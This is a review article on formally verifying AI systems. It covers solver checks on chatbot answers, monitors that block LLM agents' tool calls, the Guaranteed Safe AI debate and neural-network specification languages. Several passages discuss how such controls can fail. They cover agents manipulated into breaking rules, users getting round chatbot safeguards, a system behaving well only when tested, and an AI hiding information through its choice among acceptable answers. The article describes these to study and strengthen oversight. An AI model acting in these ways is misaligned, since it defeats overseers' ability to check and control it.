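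An and colleagues tested the system three times on each of 563 question-answer pairs about 59 documents, which gave 1,689 decisions. Nobody corrected the rules beforehand. Of these decisions, 1,131 concerned correct answers and 558 concerned answers that were wrong, incomplete or impossible to support from the document. The table compares several methods, including SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistencies between several responses, and language models that act as judges.

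| Method | Faulty answers approved | Correct answers approved | Share of approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations | 10 | 169 (15%) | 94% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 27 | 317 (28%) | 92% |
| Three language-model judges, unanimous | 30 | 366 (32%) | 92% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 118 | 976 (86%) | 89% |

An and colleagues report 99.4 per cent "soundness", which they define unusually as the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. Only 10 of the 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals, but a checker that approved nothing would score 100 per cent. About one in 18 of the approved answers was faulty, and the system withheld approval from 85 per cent of the correct answers. They consider this many withheld approvals acceptable in regulated industries, because a company can revise an unapproved answer or pass it to an employee,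 while a wrong approval may cause harm.

The table also suggests that logic alone brings little advantage. With one translation, the system did about as well as the language-model judges. Requiring three translations to agree removed most of the remaining wrong approvals, but also nearly half of the right ones. Most of the faulty answers were made by deleting or negating conditions in correct answers, so the results could differ for mistakes that chatbots make on their own.

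Human review of the rules helps. An and colleagues spent several hours correcting the rules for Ryanair's refund policy. On 62 test cases, the checker then approved 20 of the 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of the 18 faulty ones, down from two, though the reviewers had used some of these cases while making their corrections. One problem was that the policy first denies a refund to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, and later grants one to passengers who were denied boarding. A human reader takes the second statement as an exception, but the automatic translation turned both into strict rules, which contradict each other for any passenger who was denied boarding on a flight that operated.

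Feedback from the solver can also improve the chatbot's answers. On policies from six businesses, the share of answers the system approved rose from 9 to 46 per cent after three rounds of revision. On the larger benchmark, the share rose only from 10.5 to 23.6 per cent after ten rounds.

Even a correct verdict of "valid" covers only the part of the sentence that the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether it is genuine, the verdict may be "valid". The product only reports its findings, so the company has to decide whether to block the answer. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average and needs the complete answer, so a chatbot that waits for the verdict cannot show its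 reply as it writes.

### Checking what agents do

Many companies now use language models as agents that complete tasks through tool calls. These are commands to other software, such as "cancel reservation 123". A tool call already has a fixed format, so nobody has to translate it from English. Companies usually put their policy in the model's instructions, but Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, point out that instructions guide the model but don't guarantee that it complies.

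Agent-C, the system presented in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), checks every call before it runs and keeps a record of all earlier calls and their results. For example, a policy might require an agent to identify a customer before opening that customer's order. When the agent tries to open an order, the SMT solver Z3 checks whether the record, with the new call added, can be continued in a way that satisfies every rule. If the agent has not identified the order's owner, no such continuation exists, and the model must propose another call. This test is weaker than a shield's because it requires only that some permitted continuation exists, not that the agent can follow one whatever happens next.

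Kamath and colleagues used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from a standard customer service benchmark. In the table, a task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy.

| Model and tasks | Followed policy, alone | Followed policy, with Agent-C | Completed, alone | Completed, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
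| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The Agent-C paper also introduces 34 tasks in which the customer tries to get the agent to break the rules. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rules in 29 per cent of the retail cases. With it, neither model did. For a smaller open model, the checks lengthened the average ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

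Blocking a call can leave an agent stuck halfway through a task. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the agent first write a plan that spells out every branch. A verifier then checks whether any path through the plan could break a rule. In one example, the plan looks up a reservation, confirms that the customer booked it less than 24 hours ago and cancels it. The policy also requires a check that no flight on the reservation has already departed. The plan omits this check, so the verifier rejects it before the agent acts. A monitor still checks each call later, in case the agent deviates from its plan.

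He et al. tested four models on 207 tasks. The table shows the results for the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6. The third group consists of long tasks with files and documents.

| Tasks | Violations, alone | Violations, SOTERIA | Completed within policy, alone | Completed within policy, SOTERIA | Cost per task, alone | Cost per task, SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 airline | 11 | 0 | 52% | 88% | $0.32 | $0.80 |
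| 114 retail | 17 | 0 | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37 | $0.64 |
| 43 file and document | 34 | 0 | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97 | $0.43 |

The unguarded model finished 30.2 per cent of the file tasks if violations are ignored, so obeying the rules meant finishing fewer of them. In tests of two weaker models on the airline tasks, verifying the plans reduced violations only from 13 to 10 and from 27 to 24, while the monitor brought both to zero.

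The perfect scores that He and colleagues report are weaker evidence than they seem. The scores count violations of the team's formal rules, and the monitor blocks any call that would break one, so zero violations is the expected result. The team also corrected some wrong rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The rise in completed tasks is better evidence, because the monitor does not guarantee it.

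An output can satisfy the formal rules and still violate the policy if the rules don't match it. In Kamath and colleagues' retail policy, a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Their formal version accepts the original method or any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". This would allow a refund to a stranger's gift card unless another rule or the payment software prevents it. Rules about conversation are even harder to formalize. Where the policy requires the customer's consent, the agent calls a tool that records it, so the solver can prove that the record exists but not that the customer agreed. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which uses machine-checked proofs to decide whether to admit a tool call, describes its guarantees as "relative to the formal specification and trusted inputs".

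Some translation errors are easy to find without a solver. *NOMOS* (2026) compared automatically extracted rules with the list of available tools and found structural defects in 29 of 79 airline rules and 7 of 53 retail rules. Several of the defective rules depended on information that the tool never receives, and would have blocked it permanently. This comparison cannot detect a well-formed rule that means the wrong thing. *MANTRA* (2026) addresses part of that problem by using an SMT solver to check compliance tests for agents against a model of how the tools behave.

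### Rules that nobody has written, and reasons that nobody has checked

Airlines and shops have written policies, and He and colleagues needed only a few hours per benchmark to produce 24 to 41 formal rules. But much of what people ask of language models, such as summarising a report or advising on a career, has no written rules. Stating the right property is a problem for every use of solvers, and it would be a far larger problem for proposals to make general AI systems provably safe.

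Checking an output also doesn't show why the model produced it. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026) note in *VERICOT* that language models can reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. They translate each written step into logic and check whether it follows from its premises. This can expose a bad argument, but the written steps may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

An agent's reasons matter most where the rules leave it a choice. Suppose a policy allows but does not require an agent to offer a $50 voucher after a long delay, and the agent offers vouchers mainly to customers with English-sounding names. Each decision complies with the policy, so a monitor that checks decisions one at a time will pass them all. To find the discrimination, someone has to compare runs that differ only in the customer's name, as the fairness verifiers do.

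## The case against relying on proof for general AI systems

Agent-C and SOTERIA enforce rules that an airline or a shop has already written. Some researchers want to apply a similar check to far more capable AI systems, with the rule that the system must not cause serious harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known version of this proposal. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and also Clark Barrett and Sanjit Seshia, who have long worked on solvers. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) goes further and calls proof the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. Andrew Dickson, Zac Hatfield-Dodds and Ayushi Agarwal have each argued that proof cannot achieve as much as these papers claim.

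### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A guaranteed safe AI system has three parts besides the AI itself. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier guarantees that the system meets the specification, as long as the world model is right. In the water tank example, the possible water levels were the world model, and "never overflow or run dry" was part of the specification.

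The guarantee can be a proof that harm never occurs or an upper limit on its probability. The verifier can act as a gatekeeper that checks each of the AI's outputs before it takes effect, instead of analysing the AI's weights.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Part | Lowest level | Intermediate level | Highest level |
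|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 4: logical formulas that use neural networks to recognise some human concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no numerical guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proven limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

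Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, where the user at least knows how much of the search remains. Ordinary tests and automated attacks reach levels 1 to 5, which Dalrymple and colleagues consider too low for dangerous systems. They note that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A capable system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

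### What became of the main programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to this idea through Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. ARIA's *Technical Area 2, Phase 2* (2025) describes the original plan to keep a frontier AI system inside a secure facility and use it to produce narrower applications with mathematical guarantees.

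In November 2025 ARIA dropped the £18 million machine-learning part of the programme. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) gives Dalrymple's explanation that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills without a dedicated team. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (January 2026) reports his view that a complete guarantee of reliability may not arrive in time, and that controlling and limiting the damage is more realistic.

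Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, published new aims for it in May 2026. The original plan was to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified gatekeepers. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann says timely international agreement on this has become "less likely" and makes cybersecurity the first target. The programme ends in late 2027.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, offers to fund three to six teams to build software with machine-checked security proofs, and one team to attack it. In each eight-week cycle, the builders work for six weeks, the attackers work for one, and the last week is for review. ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* page that it will name the successful teams "in the coming months".

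ARIA changed the programme's focus before testing the original idea, so the change is not evidence that the idea fails. But ARIA has not shown that the idea works for a powerful general system either, and the programme now focuses on software, where the sceptics have the fewest doubts.

### Proofs about symbols and the physical world

Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes his example of the Perseverance rover. Before it landed on Mars, engineers obtained a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer.

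Dickson argues that researchers would need precise rules for the relevant part of the world and detailed data about its initial state to prove a physical outcome, and that they have neither for the threats that matter most. Dalrymple and colleagues partly accept this, saying in a footnote that even perfect knowledge of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. Researchers would have to infer those facts from data and allow generously for error.

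Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. Suppose a warehouse robot needs half a second and half a metre to stop, and the model assumes only that people move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction. A person then covers at most 1 metre while the robot brakes, so a robot that brakes whenever someone comes within 1.5 metres will never hit anyone while it is moving. The proof doesn't require predicting where anyone will walk, but it fails if someone runs, and in a busy corridor the robot might never move. A more cautious model is more likely to be right, but a system that is proved safe under it is less likely to be useful.

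DNA synthesis shows how hard it can be to find a model that is both safe and useful. Dickson holds that predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires a molecular simulation of a whole human body. Ammann proposes checking every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, it cannot infect anyone. She concedes that this check would also reject some helpful gene therapies, and that her wider plan for using it is too hard for current technology. The check also covers only infection, but a DNA sequence can be dangerous in other ways, such as by encoding a toxin.

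Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a much narrower property, that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. If the machine compares each order with a list of these pathogens, engineers don't need to simulate any biology to prove that the comparison works. Biologists must still compile the list, and the proof does not cover any pathogen they leave out.

Ammann also cites Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which beats most human players and trained in a simulation that uses three springs to represent the contact between soft rubber and ball. She acknowledges that this model has no certified error limit, so although the example shows that a crude model can work well, it falls short of what a guarantee requires. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions do not make a world model safe, because errors in observation, memory or planning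 can still lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more hopeful, citing research in which the error of a learned, simplified model can be measured.

Dickson expects any guarantees about the physical world to hold only for short periods. A formula from Dalrymple and colleagues shows why this could be a problem. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof over n steps gives a real-world probability of safety of at least

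(1 − ε)ⁿ

At ε = 0.001, that is 90 per cent after 100 steps but only 37 per cent after 1,000. Ammann proposes proving less at a time. As with a shield, the verifier can check, perhaps two steps ahead, that the system will stay in a state from which a simple backup controller can recover. A monitor also compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to the backup when they diverge. This works when the backup can still prevent harm, for example by stopping a robot, but not after a pathogen has left the laboratory.

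Dickson sometimes overstates the position he attacks. He thinks most advocates believe they can guarantee a failure rate of zero, but Martinez Suñe points out that the 2024 proposal allows a specification to include a probability of harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to doubts about world models by arguing that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must be able to predict the world well. They conclude that good enough models must be possible. This does not quite follow, because an attacker only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, while a verifier needs limits on the results of everything the system might do. The attacker's model could also consist of weights that nobody can audit.

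### Moving the problem somewhere else

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used testing library that can also verify Python programs with an SMT solver. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he supports formal methods as part of a portfolio but disputes three claims about them.

The first objection is that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools to prove useful things about those weights. This is a good argument against verifying the network directly, but it doesn't apply to a gatekeeper, which only examines the model's outputs.

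Hatfield-Dodds thinks a gatekeeper with a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers did threat modelling directly, by listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or would not happen. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. The two activities overlap, since a world model has to include the threats that matter. The remaining dispute is whether writing those threats as mathematics is worth the effort. It can be when many conditions interact, as with the park prices that two language models got wrong, but it adds little if nobody has thought of the main danger.

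The third claim is that people could use AI to write verified software instead of building general AI systems. Hatfield-Dodds likes verified software but doubts that it would replace general AI systems, because explicit programs will not match machine learning at the tasks it does best. A user can also easily turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer.

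A gatekeeper also has to guard against an AI that hides harmful effects in an acceptable answer. If 1,024 delivery schedules all meet the specification, an AI that chooses among them can convey 10 bits of information or pick the schedule that serves some other purpose. Ammann suggests demanding a proof that the solution is unique. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so it conveys at most one bit. But few practical problems have exactly one acceptable solution, so the specification would have to include a rule for picking one.

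### What the impossibility argument rules out

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, makes a more general case, that no procedure can certify alignment over an open-ended set of inputs. The argument has three main premises:

1. Alignment has a mathematical definition that depends only on how a system responds to inputs.
2. The verifier must handle a very broad class of systems, including ReLU networks of any size.
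3. For any finite set of test inputs, there are two systems that respond identically to all of them, although only one is aligned.

Agarwal concludes that no verifier can be at once sound, complete (it certifies every aligned system) and fast (its running time grows only polynomially with the system's size).

According to one theorem, a sound and complete verifier cannot be fast. For ReLU networks, this follows from the NP-completeness result of Katz and colleagues, assuming NP-complete problems have no fast solution. For systems that can run any program, Agarwal uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no verifier can always reach the right answer, however long it runs. Agarwal adds that this second part does not apply to deployed language models, because their context windows and numerical precision are limited.

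The other theorem says that a sound and fast verifier cannot be complete. Agarwal illustrates it with a system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold θ. The system is aligned if it outputs 1 for at least 95 per cent of inputs, so θ must be at most 0.05. A verifier that tests only 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets 1 every time, both at θ = 0.04, which is aligned, and at θ = 0.06, which is not. Every aligned system of this kind gives those same answers, so a sound verifier must reject them all.

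But a verifier with access to θ only has to compare it with 0.05. Agarwal states the theorem for all fast verifiers, but the proof assumes that they can only test a system on inputs. Bound propagation and MILP encodings use the weights, and one calculation can cover infinitely many inputs. The theorem is therefore a sound argument against relying on tests, but it does not apply to proofs that use the weights.

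Agarwal's experiment doesn't close this gap. It trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. Crude interval bounds proved this property for up to 49 per cent of that region but failed from 64 per cent upwards. A better verifier could settle the question for the whole region, because with two inputs, 32 ReLUs divide it into at most 529 pieces on which the network is linear, and a solver can check each piece.

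The first theorem is correct, but it concerns the worst case. It rules out a fast method that is right about *every* network in a broad class, but not a slow proof, a proof for a limited set of inputs, or a quick proof about one particular network. SAT solvers have the same kind of limit and are still useful in practice.

### Systems designed for proof

Designers can choose a system that is easy to verify, rather than having to verify an arbitrary one. For example, a loop that adds two numbers ten times will clearly stop, even though no program can decide for every other program whether it will ever stop. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest replacing some neural networks with ordinary software that AI could write from scratch or extract from a trained network.

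Engineers have already proved important properties of such software. ARIA's call for proposals cites seL4, the verified core of an operating system, and HACMS, a US military research programme in which vehicles with verified software, including a manned helicopter, withstood expert attacks. But the proof of seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person-year.

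AI is reducing the work needed to prove programs correct. ARIA reports a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications in which off-the-shelf language models had to write a program and a proof that it meets the specification. They succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean, all languages for verified programming. The benchmark dates from 2025 and models have improved greatly since, so these rates are probably out of date. A small separate program can check each proof, so nobody needs to trust the AI that wrote it.

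This progress weakens the objection that verification takes too much work. It does less to answer Dickson, who expected AI to help with proofs but thought the harder problems lay in the models and specifications, because the benchmark supplied the specifications. Ammann expects AI to help with specifications too, for example by finding surprising consequences of a draft, but wants people to audit the result in case the AI has introduced errors. Her 2026 programme thesis lists as an open question whether frontier models will stay steerable enough through 2030 to help in this way.

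Even perfect software would stop only some attacks. ARIA estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks comes from those that do not rely on deceiving people or tampering with suppliers.

### Where the disagreement lies

The two camps hold similar views on bounded components. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software. Agarwal considers complete verification practical for moderate-sized parts such as embedded controllers. Ammann recommends guaranteed safe AI for areas that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but she does not think it is a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain to specify.

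Agarwal also agrees with Dalrymple and colleagues that a guarantee is only as reliable as its assumptions. Agarwal wants every safety claim to state which inputs and specification it covers, and what it leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues want an explicit world model for much the same reason.

Ammann and Dickson disagree about how far proofs can extend beyond software. Ammann believes researchers, with AI's help, can build models of physical systems that are conservative enough to be correct and precise enough to be useful. Dickson believes they cannot do this for the most serious threats, at least in the near term. The robot example shows that such models exist for simple cases, but neither side has evidence about cases as complex as a new virus.

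Another dispute is whether narrow guarantees would reduce the largest risks. Ammann argues that the benefits of many verified applications would accumulate, and that secure infrastructure would make it harder for a rogue person or AI to cause a catastrophe. This is plausible, but weaker than the claim Tegmark and Omohundro made for proof in 2023, because secure infrastructure would protect certain targets from a dangerous AI system without making the system itself safe.

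ARIA's attack exercises, planned to run until November 2027, should show whether AI-written proofs can protect real software from skilled attackers. Testing the wider claim would require a physical system, such as a grid controller, and attackers free to create conditions its world model does not include.

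## Can the right property be written down?

Gatekeepers, verifiers, shields and repair tools all need someone to write down the rule first. Researchers disagree about why writing such rules is so hard for machine learning. Some think that no rule can be written for most learned tasks. Developers train a network to recognise pedestrians, for example, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Others think that the languages and tools for writing specifications are poor, and that better ones would remove much of the difficulty. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) argue for this second view in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*.

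### Systems that nobody can specify

The first view is easiest to understand from ordinary software. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from the US formal methods company Galois, distinguishes expensive work from work that nobody knows how to begin. Verifying GCC, a widely used compiler, would be very expensive, but researchers have already verified another compiler and know how to proceed. Nobody could start verifying a web browser, because there is no precise account of what a browser should do.

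Even PDF, which has a well-maintained standard and many programs that read it, is hard to specify. Users blame the program when a file won't open, so every PDF reader repairs faulty files, each in a slightly different way. Galois could not classify most files in a large collection as either good or bad. The company spent several years on a formal specification of PDF, but the result does not match what PDF readers do or settle what they should do.

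According to Galois, a specification is most useful when simple mathematics can express it, the system has a clear boundary, designers and users agree on it, and it remains valid when the system changes. Compilers, cryptographic libraries and the cores of operating systems meet these conditions, but most software does not.

Image recognition is further from meeting them than PDF is. Even Cordeiro and colleagues concede that a network needs to behave well only on the inputs it will receive in use, and that those inputs usually have no precise definition. Researchers usually substitute small regions around the training examples, which leads to local robustness.

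They reply that a property can be useful without being a full definition. With local robustness, people still decide picture by picture what counts as a pedestrian, and the formula covers altered pictures that no dataset contains. So developers need some specifications even for tasks learned from data, and the quality of the specification language matters.

### A query in VNN-LIB 1.0

VNN-LIB, the standard language for queries to neural network verifiers, describes only the property. The network comes in a separate file, usually in ONNX, a common format for exchanging trained models. Take the one-neuron network y = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) again, with the specification that y never exceeds 0.98 when x₁ is between 0 and 0.5 and x₂ between 0 and 1. The assertions in VNN-LIB 1.0 are:

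```
(assert (>= X0 0.0))
(assert (<= X0 0.5))
(assert (>= X1 0.0))
(assert (<= X1 1.0))
(assert (> Y0 0.98))
```

The operator comes before the values it compares, so `(<= X0 0.5)` means X0 ≤ 0.5. Names that begin with X stand for inputs and names that begin with Y for outputs, both numbered from 0.

The last line negates the specification, because VNN-LIB can express only the search for a counterexample. Users have to write this negation by hand, and it is easy to get wrong. If class 0 must score higher than classes 1 and 2, a counterexample is an input where Y1 ≥ Y0 *or* Y2 ≥ Y0. A user who writes "and" makes the verifier search only for inputs where both classes score at least as high as class 0. Scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 violate the property but do not match that query, so the verifier could report a proof for a network that violates the property.

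Queries are also long. Cordeiro and colleagues show part of a robustness query for a classifier with 792 inputs. The property can be written in one line of mathematics but takes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB, so few people will read the whole query.

Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, list more basic faults.

| Missing from version 1.0 | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A formal syntax | Verifiers accept different, incompatible variants of the language |
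| Types for numbers | Users cannot state whether a proof should hold for exact real numbers or for the rounded numbers that computers use |
| A formal meaning | Nobody can prove that a tool reads or writes queries correctly |
| Support for several networks, inputs or outputs | Users have to merge networks into one file before they can compare them |

Merging has two drawbacks. The user verifies a different file from the one that will run in practice, and the verifier cannot reuse results about one copy of a network for another.

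### Constraints moved into the network

People who propose problems for the verification competition have often changed the network because they could not express the property. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the proposers' descriptions. In a benchmark called ml4acopf, a network predicts how to run an electricity grid. Its predictions should obey physical constraints, for example that the net power at each point equals the sum of the flows in the lines connected to it. Some of these constraints involve sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB lacks. The proposers therefore added a component to the network that calculates how badly each prediction violates the constraints, so the query only has to limit that number.

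LinearizeNN concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A simple linear model approximates the network, and the network's output should stay within a margin of the model's prediction, so the property relates the output to the input. For example, if the model predicts 0.5x + 0.1 for input x and the margin is 0.05, then y − 0.5x must lie between 0.05 and 0.15, where y is the network's output. LinearizeNN adds a skip connection, which carries the inputs past the other layers to the end of the network, and a further layer that does the subtraction, so that the query needs only two fixed limits.

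In a third benchmark, the database index originally consisted of several networks, and the first chose which of the others would answer. Verifiers did not conveniently support this selection step, so the benchmark's proposers trained one larger network instead.

The first two changes move part of the specification into the model file, where someone reading the query will not see it. The third is more serious, because a proof about the replacement does not apply to the original system.

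### VNN-LIB 2.0

A VNN-LIB 2.0 query gives the version of the language, declares the networks and then lists the assertions. Each declaration states the type and shape of every input and output. For example, `float32 [1,10]` means one row of ten 32-bit numbers. A checker can then reject many mistakes before verification starts, including an index outside the declared shape, a comparison between numbers of different types, or the constant 0.5 where the type allows only whole numbers.

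Users can also declare a hidden layer and constrain its values, which is useful for studying how one part of a network encodes its input for another. If they declare two networks, they can mark them as equal, or as having the same structure but different weights. The second option is useful for comparing a network with its retrained or compressed version.

A language for queries about networks also needs a definition of what a network computes, which ONNX does not provide. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the ONNX documentation describes convolution, one of the main operations in image networks, in a single sentence with no formula. A working group has been developing precise definitions for part of ONNX since 2024 and has not announced a release date.

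Roy and colleagues deal with this through a *network theory*, a list of what any model format must supply: its number types, its models, a way to refer to values inside them, the function that each model computes, and the meaning of comparison and arithmetic. They define VNN-LIB 2.0 in terms of this list, so if a new version of ONNX adds a number type, only the theory for ONNX has to change. However, a query has an exact meaning only once someone has supplied an exact meaning for the network.

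Many verifiers treat networks as functions on exact real numbers, although computers round at every step. In version 2.0, a user explicitly permits this by giving every input and output the type `real`.

Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a proof assistant that checks definitions and proofs for errors. This enforces consistency between the language's syntax and meaning, and gives developers a basis for proving their own tools correct.

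### Monotonicity in two copies

Suppose a network computes a credit score from income and debt, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The property is that a higher income never lowers the score when debt stays the same. As with individual fairness, the query needs two copies of the network. After the line with the version number, it could read:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A float32 [2])
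  (declare-output B float32 [1]))

(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C float32 [2])
  (declare-output D float32 [1]))

(assert (>= A[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= C[0] 1.0))
(assert (< A[0] C[0]))
(assert (and (>= A[1] 0.0) (<= A[1] 1.0)))
(assert (== A[1] C[1]))
(assert (> B[0] D[0]))
```

A and C are the two applicants, and B and D are their scores. Element 0 is income and element 1 is debt. The assertions describe two people with the same debt, the second of whom earns more but scores lower. If the score is max(0, 2 × income − debt), no such pair exists, so the network is monotonic.

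The line `(equal-to f)` requires both names to refer to the same model file, so the verifier can reuse limits from one copy in the other. In version 1.0, the user would have had to build a double network first.

The new language also makes the taxiway workaround unnecessary, because one assertion can now mention both inputs and outputs. The ml4acopf workaround is still necessary, because users still cannot write a sine. The language's only arithmetic operations are addition, subtraction and multiplication.

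### Uptake in the 2026 competition

All 24 benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition came in both versions of the language. In the extended track, four of the six benchmarks came only in version 2.0, including monotonicity properties for the ACAS Xu networks and comparisons between networks with the same structure. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could handle most of the version 2.0 files and used the old version when a file contained something they did not support. The organisers want to use only version 2.0 the following year.

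This is fast adoption for a standard released in the same year, but most of the problems written in the new format didn't need it. The four benchmarks that did need it contain 200 of the 3,618 problems, and only six of the thirteen tools appear in the extended track's ranking. On one of the four, about adaptive cruise control with non-linear constraints, the best tool solved all 50 problems and two others solved 49. Some verifiers can therefore already check richer properties than most users have given them.

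### From metres to network inputs

The monotonicity query does not record that element 0 is income. If the network's file lists debt first, the same query tests whether more debt ever lowers the score, and the verifier reports sensible behaviour as a counterexample. Type checking cannot catch this mistake, because both elements are 32-bit numbers.

This is a simple case of the *embedding gap*, the difference between the terms people use to describe a problem and the numeric vectors a network receives. Daggitt and colleagues designed the specification language Vehicle to bridge this gap.

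Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a crosswind. At each time step the wind speed changes by at most 1 metre per step, and a sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25 metres. The network receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, and outputs a change c in the car's sideways velocity. Whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, the network must satisfy

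|c + 2x − y| < 1.25

The term 2x − y equals x + (x − y), which is where the car would be next if it moved sideways as far as it did in the last step. The network's correction c has to bring that point to less than 1.25 metres from the centre. Sensor errors can throw this estimate off by up to 0.75 metres, since x counts twice and y once, and the change in wind can add another metre. The car therefore ends up less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, still on the road. The next reading will be within 3.25 metres, so the same argument applies at every later step.

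The network does not receive metres, however. The program around it first converts each reading with the formula (x + 4)/8. In terms of the converted readings x₀ and x₁, the rule becomes

2.75 < c + 16x₀ − 8x₁ < 5.25, for x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625

An engineer can check the version in metres against the design of the car but would learn little from the number 0.09375. In Vehicle, the user writes the rule in metres together with the conversion formula. The compiler then translates it for three kinds of tool:

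- For the verifier Marabou, it produces two queries, one for each way of breaking the rule, and converts any counterexample back into metres.
- For training, it produces a loss through a differentiable logic.
- For Agda, it produces a statement of the rule that the user can combine with the argument about the road.

Agda uses Vehicle's record of the verifier's result instead of repeating the verification. The record includes a fingerprint of the network file, so the proof stops working if someone retrains the network. Daggitt and colleagues have proved that the translations for training and verification are logically equivalent to the original rule, but they have not proved this for the translation to Agda.

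The conversion is hard because VNN-LIB has variables only for the network's inputs and outputs, so the compiler has to solve equations to remove all other variables. If a specification applies the network to x₀ = a + b and x₁ = a − b, the compiler must work out that a = (x₀ + x₁)/2 and b = (x₀ − x₁)/2. With the standard method, the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of variables, reaching hundreds of millions for a 784-pixel image of a digit. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes a method whose running time grew in proportion to the size of the input on a set of typical specifications.

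The compiler still rejects properties that alternate between "for every" and "there exists". For example, a bank might want to prove that for every refused applicant there is some affordable change that would lead to approval. This property is clear, but a verifier that only searches for one satisfying input cannot settle it in a single query.

Yes-or-no inputs, which a network might receive as 1 or 0, are another difficulty. If the query allows only these two values, the verifier has to consider separate cases, and ten such inputs give 1,024 combinations. Users therefore often allow any value from 0 to 1. A proof over this range still holds for 0 and 1, but a counterexample may contain a meaningless value such as 0.97.

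The compiler must also be able to work backwards from the network's inputs to the user's quantities. It can do this for a change of units, but not when the user's quantity is a pedestrian's position and the network's input is a photograph. Daggitt and colleagues say that Vehicle is not easy to apply to vision or language, which lack clear criteria of correctness.

### Pictures and sentences

One way round this is to produce the pictures with a second, generative network. In the competition's cGAN benchmark, the generator receives the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings, and generates a camera image. Another network estimates the distance from that image. The benchmark's proposers joined the two networks and required the estimate to stay close to the distance given to the generator. This turns a property of images with thousands of pixels into a property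 of five inputs. The two best tools proved it in 8 of 21 cases and found violations in 12.

A similar benchmark uses a generator that slants handwritten digits in realistic ways. Several tools settled all 72 of its problems, proving 64 and finding violations in 8.

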